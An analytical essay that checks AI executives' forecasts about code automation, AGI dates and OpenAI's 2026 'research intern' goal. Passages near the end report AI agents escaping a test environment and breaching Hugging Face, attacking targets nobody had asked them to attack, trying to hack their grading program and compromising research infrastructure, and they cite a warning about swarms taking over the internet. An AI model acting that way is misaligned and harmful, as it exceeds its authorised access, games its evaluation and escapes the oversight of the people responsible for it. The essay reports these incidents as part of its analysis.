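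Amodei told the CFR audience that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as such tasks remained, though he also thought AI would eventually take over "all those little islands". He later complained to Patel that people had misunderstood him, and he was right on one point, since many had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers.

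Redwood Research accepts that Amodei is often misinterpreted. It mainly objects that he called the forecast "absolutely true" when it probably wasn't, qualified this only when Benioff pressed him, and left journalists to repeat the stronger version. He had an incentive to do this, since the stronger version made his forecast and his company's progress look better. Redwood therefore advises readers not to put much trust in his off-the-cuff statements, even about simple facts, and asks Anthropic to formally publish the share of its code that AI writes and explain how it measured this.

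That advice has held up well. The figure Anthropic published in 2026 was lower than the one its leaders had been giving in interviews, and a footnote explained the difference. Still, the post praises Amodei for making a checkable forecast, and its author worried that criticism would discourage executives from making more. Most of them have never given a date as near or a quantity as definite as his.

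### From lines of code to jobs

Patel's objection was more basic. Programmers write in languages that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates the result into instructions for the machine. Compilers already "write all the lines of software" in that sense, he said, so the number of lines a machine writes is a different thing from the improvement in productivity. Amodei agreed, and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He then described a spectrum, which runs roughly as follows:

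1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of the lines.
3. AI does 90% of software engineering tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of today's software engineering tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei expects even the last of these to happen, but he gave Patel no date for it. He also thinks engineers could keep their jobs after AI can do all of today's tasks, because they would move to managing AI and other higher-level work. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes him as saying that when AI writes 90% of the lines, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers", who edit Claude's code, write the hardest 10% or supervise several AI models.

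Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, explains why a large change in who writes the code can have a small effect on the whole job. If a part of the job that takes up a fraction p of the time becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of an engineer's time and becomes ten times faster. The whole job speeds up by 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37 times. Even if writing code took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times, because meetings, design, testing and review would take as long as before. If writing code became ten times faster and that other work became twice as fast, the job would speed up by 1/(0.35 + 0.03), or about 2.6 times. So AI would raise productivity much more by going from writing lines of code to doing whole tasks than by going from writing 90% of lines to 100%.

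Amodei's own numbers fit this pattern. In the same conversation where he said AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, he estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's overall progress by only 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. By Amdahl's law, writing code ten times faster would produce that overall speedup if writing code made up 14% to 19% of the work.

The formula assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, but Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. If reviewing the extra code in the example above took an additional tenth of the original working day, the overall speed-up would drop from 1.37 to 1.20. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs first, which should recover some of that time.

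AI can also write code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. No engineer was going to spend that long on it, so the fixes raised AI's share of the code without replacing anyone's work.

This effect could be very large. In the second quarter of 2026, up to a fifth of Anthropic's merged code could not be credited to Claude, and output per engineer was eight times its 2024 level. On these figures alone, each engineer could have been writing up to 1.6 times as much code by hand as two years earlier, even though people's share had fallen to a fifth or less. Accounts like Cherny's make this unlikely, and people did not write all of the uncredited code. But a high AI share is compatible with people writing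 as much code by hand as before.

People disagree about how much more productive the engineers became. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have little value. One reader, who would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold, replied that engineers are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much.

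Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, and such polls can be unreliable. Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers felt faster when they used AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that inside Anthropic the gains were "really unambiguous", since a company under so much commercial pressure would notice if its tools were slowing it down. That is a fair argument that the effect is positive, but it doesn't show whether the gain is 20% or 300%.

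By the autumn of 2026, the volume of code had become nearly useless as a guide to productivity. Europa Press reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The multiple for the previous quarter was eight. Unless the company changed how it counts, daily code per engineer grew more than fivefold in about three months. Yet Anthropic said in its prospectus only that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, and it based this on models it had yet to build.

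Measures of who directs the work are more informative than the share of code AI writes. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), while Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code that month. Claude is also improving quickly at whole tasks. In May, it succeeded without correction in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions at Anthropic, up from 26% six months before, although another copy of Claude judged the sessions and people chose which tasks to give Claude.

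Amodei has also made forecasts about whole tasks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to Fortune. The twelve months end in January 2027. A few weeks later he told Patel that end-to-end coding would arrive in "one or two years", barring a major disruption, which extends the latest date to February 2028. The Davos forecast was explicitly about the industry, so it is clear whose work he meant. But "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and there is still no agreed way to count a task.

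## Dates for human-level AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are trying to build a system that matches or beats people at most mental work, a broader goal than automating all of software engineering. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman have all given dates for it, as has Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that he thought it had already arrived.

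The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly give their forecasts in years from the day they speak, so readers need to convert the forecasts to calendar dates before comparing them. Someone who says "four years" in 2024 and "two years" in 2026 has predicted 2028 both times, though a journalist may well report that the forecast has moved closer.

### Amodei since 2023

In August 2023, Amodei told Patel that within two or three years, or between August 2025 and August 2026, someone might talk to a model for an hour or so and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". When they spoke again in February 2026, Patel told Amodei he had been right. Patel still found the result unsatisfying, because he had assumed that such a system could automate large parts of white-collar work. But Amodei had said in 2023 that a model might pass this conversational test before it could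 take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He deserves less credit than he would for a firm forecast, because he said only that it "could" happen, but the ability did arrive about when he thought it would.

Amodei told the US Senate that models were two to three years from potentially helping people carry out large-scale biological attacks. In the 2023 interview, he explained to Patel that he didn't mean this was certain, and that "it could be 50-50". So when Amodei says something is "two or three years" away, he may mean that the chance of it happening by then is closer to even than to certain.

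Since 2024 Amodei has given dates for something much stronger, which he calls "powerful AI" or the "country of geniuses". He described it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that it could emerge as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. Soon afterwards he said on a podcast that "we are rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers" (Fridman, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

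In January 2025, in an essay on chip exports, Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. Two months later, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The company's definition included "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" and the ability to use the same computer interfaces as human workers and to interface with the physical world. The dates had hardly changed since October 2024, but the forecasts had become more confident, going from "as early as" to "most likely" and then to a plain expectation.

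In January 2026 Amodei was cautious again, writing in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be "considerably further out".

| Date of statement | Forecast | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Powerful AI, "as early as 2026", perhaps much later | 2026 or later |
| January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, "most likely" | 2026–2027 |
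| March 2025 | Powerful AI (Anthropic's official expectation) | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI, in as little as one to two years | January 2027 to January 2028, or later |
| February 2026 | Country of geniuses in one to three years, "50/50" | February 2027 to February 2029 |
| February 2026 | Country of geniuses within ten years, 90% | By about the end of 2035 |

The early end of Amodei's range has moved from 2026 to early 2027, and the late end has moved further. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, but eleven months later Amodei thought it only about as likely as not by February 2029. The forecast date is getting later, though slowly, and the 2024 essay had allowed for a much longer wait. Amodei remembered the essay as firmer than it was. He told Patel he had written that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", although he added that this was a hunch and that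 he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

His current hunch is also unclear. In his fullest statement, he gave 50/50 odds on "one to two, maybe more like one to three" years. A few minutes later he had "a hunch that we're going to get there within a year or two", and "very high conviction" that it would happen within a few years. Later still, he described a scenario in which the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, and said a wait of about three years was the longest he found plausible. These statements conflict, because if he thinks 2028 is near the slow end, his probability of getting there by February 2029 should be far above 50%.

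### What 90% in ten years implies

One way to test whether the long forecast and the short one fit together is to assume that the country of geniuses has the same chance of arriving in each year, q, as long as it hasn't arrived already. Its chance of arriving within n years is then:

P(n) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

For P(10) to be 90%, q has to be 1 − 0.1^(1/10), or about 21% a year. The table gives the results for that figure and the two higher ones Amodei mentioned later in the interview.

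| Chance within ten years | Chance each year | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| 95% | 26% | 45% | 59% |
| 99% | 37% | 60% | 75% |

If the yearly chance is constant, a 90% chance within ten years means an almost exactly 50% chance within three. So anyone who accepts Amodei's ten-year figure and has no view about which years are likelier should also accept the three-year version of his hunch. The two-year version is a stronger claim, because a constant yearly chance gives only 37% within two years. For an even chance by then, the yearly chance would have to be higher at first, for example 29% for the first two years and 18% for the other eight.

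A curve that starts high and then drops makes sense for someone who thinks that current methods will probably work soon, and that if they don't, the cause will be some obstacle that takes much longer to overcome. This fits the doubts Amodei says he still has, which are about wars and tasks whose results are hard to verify.

Someone who believed human-level AI had a constant chance of arriving each year would say "50% within three years" in 2026, and would say it again in 2027 or 2030 if it still hadn't arrived. Their forecast date would move a year later every year without any change of mind. But Amodei says he is following a smooth exponential, and someone who extends a trend to a threshold should expect the date to stay fixed. If it moves later, progress has been slower than expected or the threshold was further away than it looked.

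### Legg's fixed date and Hassabis's moving one

Legg's date has barely changed in fifteen years. On his blog in 2011, he gave a probability distribution for human-level AI that peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028. In October 2023 he told Patel that he still thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. By AGI he meant a machine that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can.

Keeping the same date for that long takes more confidence than it seems to. Suppose that in 2011 a forecaster gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. If 2026 ends without AGI, the first 40% is ruled out. Only 10 of the remaining 60 percentage points fall in the next two years, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 drops to 10/60, or about 17%. A forecaster who still says 50% at that point must think that the evidence since 2011 has been much more favorable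 to AGI by 2028 than they originally expected.

Hassabis has changed his forecast a great deal, and less steadily than the press has suggested. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes an estimate that only shrank, from the "at least five to ten years" he gave for a long time, to three to five in early 2026, and then to two to three in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* that October. Hassabis told the newspaper, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." But he had already said three to five years in January 2025, before he said five to ten that March. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* notes that outlets disagree about how his forecast changed, and that some cite longer windows from Davos and from a summit in India in February. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) has the fullest record for the rest of 2026.

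| Date of statement | Wait | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 |
| April 2026 | "Very likely" within five years | By April 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | June 2029 to June 2031, give or take one year |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

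The range he gave in October 2026 lies entirely inside the one he gave in January 2025. Over those 21 months, the middle of his range moved from January 2029 to September 2032, then back to April 2029. He has moved his date closer since March 2025, as he says, but only to about where it was in January 2025.

The jump in early 2025 is hard to explain by anything Hassabis learned, because he gave the two ranges only two months apart and they don't overlap. He was probably speaking loosely at least once, in which case any range he gives could be off by several years. The 2026 changes are smaller and go in one direction, so they look more like a response to evidence. 澎湃新闻 links the latest one partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs, which planned to start its first human trials by the end of 2026. That would be weak evidence for AGI, because a system can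 be excellent at designing drugs without being general.

Hassabis has kept the same definition of human-level AI: a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He doesn't count high scores on standard tests as meeting it. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a model only on knowledge from before one of Einstein's breakthroughs and see whether it could make that breakthrough. In 程's version, the knowledge stops at 1901 and the model has to produce the papers of 1905, including special relativity, while in Kanchwala's it stops at 1911 and the model has to produce general relativity.

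Either version would be much easier to judge than most definitions of AGI, because the right answer is already known. But the test would be hard to run. People had written far less by 1911 than today's models train on, so a model could fail for lack of text. It could also pass because a single later physics book was left in the data by mistake. And a system could meet the definition but still fail the test, because almost no human could have done what Einstein did.

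### Altman's dates and Brockman's declaration

Altman's dates for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, have moved earlier. In May 2023, OpenAI said it might be achievable within ten years, or by May 2033. In September 2024, Altman wrote in his essay *The Intelligence Age* that it might come in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In a speech in India in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, or around early 2028. None of these statements came with a probability.

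Sam Altman's remarks about AGI don't show a clear trend. In November 2024 he said of how to build it, "We basically know what to go do." In 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term". By July 2026 he was saying on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, as 龙 reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In the same conversation, he admitted that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and its upcoming models.

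In August, Heath (2026) reported in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* that Altman did not think OpenAI had reached AGI, but expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said OpenAI was "80% of the way" there.

The deadline for this forecast, 31 December 2026, is the most precise date in the record. But Altman was forecasting his own choice of words. The forecast will come true if he decides in late December that the name fits some unreleased model, which outsiders won't be able to examine. A miss would show, at most, that he was unwilling to use the name.

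Brockman went further on 3 September, eight days after Heath's article, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

His other remarks were more guarded. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was giving his own opinion and avoided a corporate announcement.

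AGI had once been a key term in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, so declaring it would have had consequences for both companies. By September 2026 the declaration had no downside for OpenAI and drew attention to a new product. That makes it weaker evidence of what Brockman believed, although he may well have believed it. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

OpenAI could use the fixed standard in its charter, under which AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared Brockman's words with that definition. Astra was a large advance, especially at operating ordinary software, but nobody had shown that it met the standard. If the charter's definition includes physical work, Altman's own timetable counts against Brockman, because Altman told the podcast in July that robots were still two to three years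 from reaching a mass public as ChatGPT did.

Seven weeks after Brockman said AGI had probably arrived, Hassabis said it was two to three years away. They run rival laboratories and could both see roughly what the best models of 2026 could do, so most of their disagreement must be about what "AGI" means. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave an example of how loosely the word can be used. According to 程, he said on a podcast that he thought AGI was here now, then said there was zero chance that thousands of AI agents could build a company like Nvidia by themselves.

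### The dates against the AI of December 2026

Anthropic's official forecast of powerful AI, late 2026 or early 2027, has the nearest deadline of these forecasts. It is already late 2026, and most people would say that early 2027 ends in March. Astra comes close to meeting the computer-use part of the definition. OpenAI says Astra can lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return, using the same programs that people use for those jobs. It isn't clear how often Astra makes serious errors.

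The standard of a Nobel Prize winner is harder to apply. In mathematics, AI had reached a comparable level by late 2026, when OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking results. But the forecast covered most fields, and it described AI that does an expert's work from start to finish. In September, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, so people were presumably still leading most of the rest. AI research is the field where Anthropic has the strongest reasons to hand control to Claude and the most data on how well Claude does.

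Amodei gave Patel a simpler test. If the country of geniuses existed, he said, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. In September 2026 he was still writing about the time left before models reach "critical levels of capability", so he evidently didn't think the country of geniuses existed yet. AI is most advanced in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. Amodei had said in February that his doubts were about tasks where a computer can't do this. Anthropic's forecast was probably too early, perhaps by a year or two, but that would still be much more accurate than most people would have predicted in October 2024.

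Hassabis's window, Legg's even odds and Altman's latest date for superintelligence are further off, and none of them can be judged before 2028. Musk, who usually gives the earliest dates, has repeatedly said that AI will surpass the smartest human this year or next.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) also wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since "roughly this summer", mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He gave no figure for the increase.

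Public evidence supports a speed-up in 2026 but doesn't confirm his date or explanation. The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss came in February, months before the summer, and Anthropic's faster progress might have been a one-off gain from reinforcement learning.

In February, Amodei had estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by only 15% to 20%. That figure would need to have grown several-fold by the summer for AI to be the main cause of a drastic acceleration. This is possible, since Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions had nearly tripled in the six months to May, but the companies hold the evidence that would settle it.

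In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In the same essay, Amodei describes the incident as a swarm of AI agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the program grading them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similarly bad aims "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

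Those 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027, so it's too early to judge the warning. It will be hard to judge even then, because it concerns what a swarm could do, and an internet that still works in October 2027 won't refute it. A better check would be whether agents in a sealed test can take over a large simulated network by then without being stopped. Researchers could define such a test now, before anyone knows the result.

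### Forecasting something while trying to slow it

Amodei published the warning as part of an argument for slowing down, and he proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

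*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei hopes that slowing down might give safety researchers "an extra year or two". Adding that time to his February 2026 hunch would move the window from 2027–2029 to between February 2028 and February 2031. If no "country of geniuses" exists in March 2029, either Amodei was wrong about the technology or the world slowed down as he advised.

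In 2023 he told Patel that the main reason his forecast might fail was a decision to slow down for safety. He didn't mention a deliberate slowdown in February 2026, when he explained his remaining 10% of doubt. Seven months later he was asking for a slowdown.

A forecaster in this position really has two forecasts, one for a world that slows down and one for a world that doesn't. The overall probability combines them:

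P(arrival) = P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown) + P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of reaching some level by 2029 if companies go as fast as they can and a 25% chance if they slow down, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%. The overall probability is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 40%. If the forecaster publishes only the overall probability, nobody can tell whether a miss came from misjudging the technology or the politics. Publishing the three separate estimates lets a checker score the slowdown forecast, and then whichever of the other two applies.

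Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as a slowdown. Amodei wrote that under his plan "progress will still seem fast", so outsiders couldn't recognise a slowdown by looking at the models. They might also struggle to tell a deliberate slowdown from a year of disappointing progress. The embedded evaluators could help, because they would see whether a company had held back a training run for safety reasons or had failed to make it work.

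How much this matters depends on how much the forecaster controls. Altman has almost complete control over whether he calls an internal system AGI by New Year, and a lot of control over release dates. In September, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Someone who forecast the release date from the model's abilities alone could have judged those abilities correctly and still predicted too early a date.

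Amodei's forecast is about the first "country of geniuses" that anyone builds, so OpenAI or Google could still meet his dates if Anthropic alone slowed down. He would have a good excuse for missing them only if limits on the pace of progress had actually restricted the other leading companies too. In November he was still proposing such limits, and the only part of his plan that Anthropic had fully put into practice was access for evaluators, which doesn't slow anyone down by itself. Unless that changes, anyone checking his forecast should use the dates he gave in February.

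## OpenAI's dated goals for automating its own research

On 28 October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a livestream that the company aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. These goals are easier to check than AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would build the researcher and explain what the term meant, instead of trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

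Altman then posted a summary on X that included the sentence "We may totally fail at this goal", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported. He thought the possible effects were large enough that the public should know about the goal anyway. The post clearly presented the date as a goal, not a forecast, but The Information wrote the next day about Pachocki's "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI "expects" to have. Altman also gave no probability of failure. "May totally fail" could mean a 10% chance or a 70% chance, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the intern goal.

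The first date was ambitious but in line with the faster of the trends that forecasters were using. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a month after the livestream, had a task horizon 2.3 doublings short of 24 hours, or three working days. AI would reach 24 hours at the start of September 2026 if the horizon doubled every four months, and at the end of March 2027 if it doubled every seven.

### What OpenAI meant by an intern

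A later statement by Pachocki makes three working days a reasonable target to use. In October 2025, he gave no test for whether a system qualified as the intern. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports only that the intern was supposed to speed up human research significantly. Altman added that it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips AI companies use to train and run their models.

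In March 2026, six months before the deadline, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review more specifically that the intern would be a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days" (*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, 2026). According to Hvylya's summary of the same interview, *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*, the intern would handle small research problems "by itself".

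On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its research intern goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI had fixed part of the definition in advance: the length of the tasks had been public since March. The new definition measures that length as a few days of a skilled researcher's work instead of any person's, which makes the standard slightly harder to meet. But it also adds the words "well-defined" and "under human direction", which both make it easier. Multi-day tasks were previously the intern's purpose and are now one kind of task it can do. The new definition no longer mentions GPUs.

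OpenAI did not specify a success rate in any version of the goal. This omission matters more than the changes in wording, because an agent that completes one multi-day task in twenty "can" carry out such tasks in some sense. It is therefore hard to say what result in September 2026 would have obliged OpenAI to announce that it had failed.

### How much the researchers use agents

Much of the evidence OpenAI published with its verdict is about how much its staff use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work.

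Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, restated this as "more than three days of research output" for each human day, a different claim that OpenAI had no data to support. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objected, the company hadn't shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science. Six hours an agent spends on a mistake add as much to the total as six hours spent on a discovery. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures, although it also used the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, a post aimed at customers.

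By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a chart in which the median stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 in June and climbs steeply from late July. He guesses that the steep climb began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the rise came from using a more expensive model rather than from doing more work.

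The same problem affects the later figures. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the median had reached $2,400 a day by October, four times the mid-August figure. OpenAI said a shift to more expensive models was one of several causes of the increase.

Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they had much more compute to run them on. Smaller but more convincing evidence comes from the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. People stop asking colleagues for help when they can get it elsewhere, and OpenAI found no sign that they had taken their questions to another support channel staffed by people.

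### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are the closest match to the definition. For the September post, OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

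OpenAI published more figures on 18 November in a second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). These covered tasks that agents completed with no human intervention, and EconoTimes reports them for two lengths of task. Three working days is well beyond both. A rough estimate for tasks of that length is possible with the curve METR uses for task horizons, fitted to the geometric midpoint of each range:

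| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Three working days (extrapolated) | 3% | 17% |

The curve is drawn through only two points, so the last row could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, it suggests that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents could sometimes finish a task of a few days on their own, but usually failed. That fits the words "can carry out". People don't normally delegate work to someone who fails at it five times out of six, so it fits Pachocki's description in March much less well.

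If people stepped in on more than half of the successes, the success rate with help was more than double the unaided rate. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate with help would have been over 26% in March, and it was presumably much higher by the autumn. Real interns get help too, so "under human direction" is a fair condition, but OpenAI needed to say how much direction it meant. The definition covers both an agent that asks one question on the second day and one that needs a correction every hour, though the first is far more useful.

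The rise since March may also overstate how much the agents improved, because OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which delivers models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and the success rates stayed fixed, increasing monitoring from a fifth of the tasks to half would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 52%. OpenAI reported that agents were doing notably more monitoring in August than in January. The rise could instead understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave harder tasks to agents they had come to trust.

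Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the November data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At a success rate of 80%, benchmark scores imply that OpenAI's models can handle tasks 33 times as long as the ones they handle inside the company. Naam's figures put the 80% horizon inside the company at about 12 minutes, which roughly agrees with the 16 or so from the curve above. Some of the gap between benchmark and internal results may exist because researchers ask for things no one could do, while benchmark designers try to make sure their tasks can be solved. Even a much smaller gap would mean that an extrapolation from METR's benchmark, like the one that puts a 24-hour horizon at the start of September 2026, is weak evidence of when an AI can do an intern's job.

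### Whether research got faster

Pachocki's first description of the intern, as something that would speed up human research, may be the one OpenAI came closest to meeting. In a survey of 101 people for the November post, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents get as much done as ten without them:

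productivity gain = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 times

Larger teams usually get less out of each extra member, so the true gain may be smaller. The answers are also hypothetical and come from people who like their tools. But 1.7 is still a big speed-up, and it is more believable than 3.1 or the 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher that OpenAI reported for October.

People still supplied most of the judgement. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in 2026, and the people OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI could still have an AI research intern, since few laboratories let interns choose the research programme.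 But humans may not remain central. Interviewees said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the sharply lower loss, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

OpenAI probably met the goal as it worded it in September. It is doubtful that the company met the goal as Pachocki described it in March, and nobody can settle whether it met the one he and Altman announced in October 2025.

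### When one company sets, measures and grades the goal

Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the goal, written the definition, collected the data and judged its own result. OpenAI also sells the product it was judging. It therefore made every debatable choice itself, some of them after seeing the results. Its verdict could still be correct, but outsiders can't rerun the classifier on the same tasks or examine the omitted tasks.

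Anthropic's disclosures have a different weakness. Its index of how much AI research and development Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but the index relies partly on Claude's ratings. Anthropic also let METR independently assess its recent acceleration, and METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of it. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible and thinks OpenAI has "set the bar for transparency". Readers can examine far more of OpenAI's numbers, though Anthropic's conclusion comes from an outside evaluator. An outside evaluator with access to OpenAI's task records could offer both detailed numbers and an independent judgment.

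OpenAI still deserves a good deal of credit. It set its goal for a specific month less than a year away and admitted that it might fail. Amodei's forecast about code also had a near date, but no such admission. OpenAI announced its result with a definition, a methods appendix and several facts that weaken its case, including how often people had to step in. It also disclosed the 25% figure for serving code, which no outsider could have discovered. The company wants the law to require AI developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, though it hasn't given a date for its own next update.

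### The training restrictions of July and August 2026

As the intern's deadline approached, OpenAI held back some of the work meant to produce the intern's successors. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service that gives agents closed-off environments to work in during training. It brought the service back with many more restrictions. In response to the Hugging Face breach, it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Until 6 August, most of the computing capacity in experiments with Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

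OpenAI added a second set of restrictions on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. Researchers could now run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the next week, GPU capacity for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

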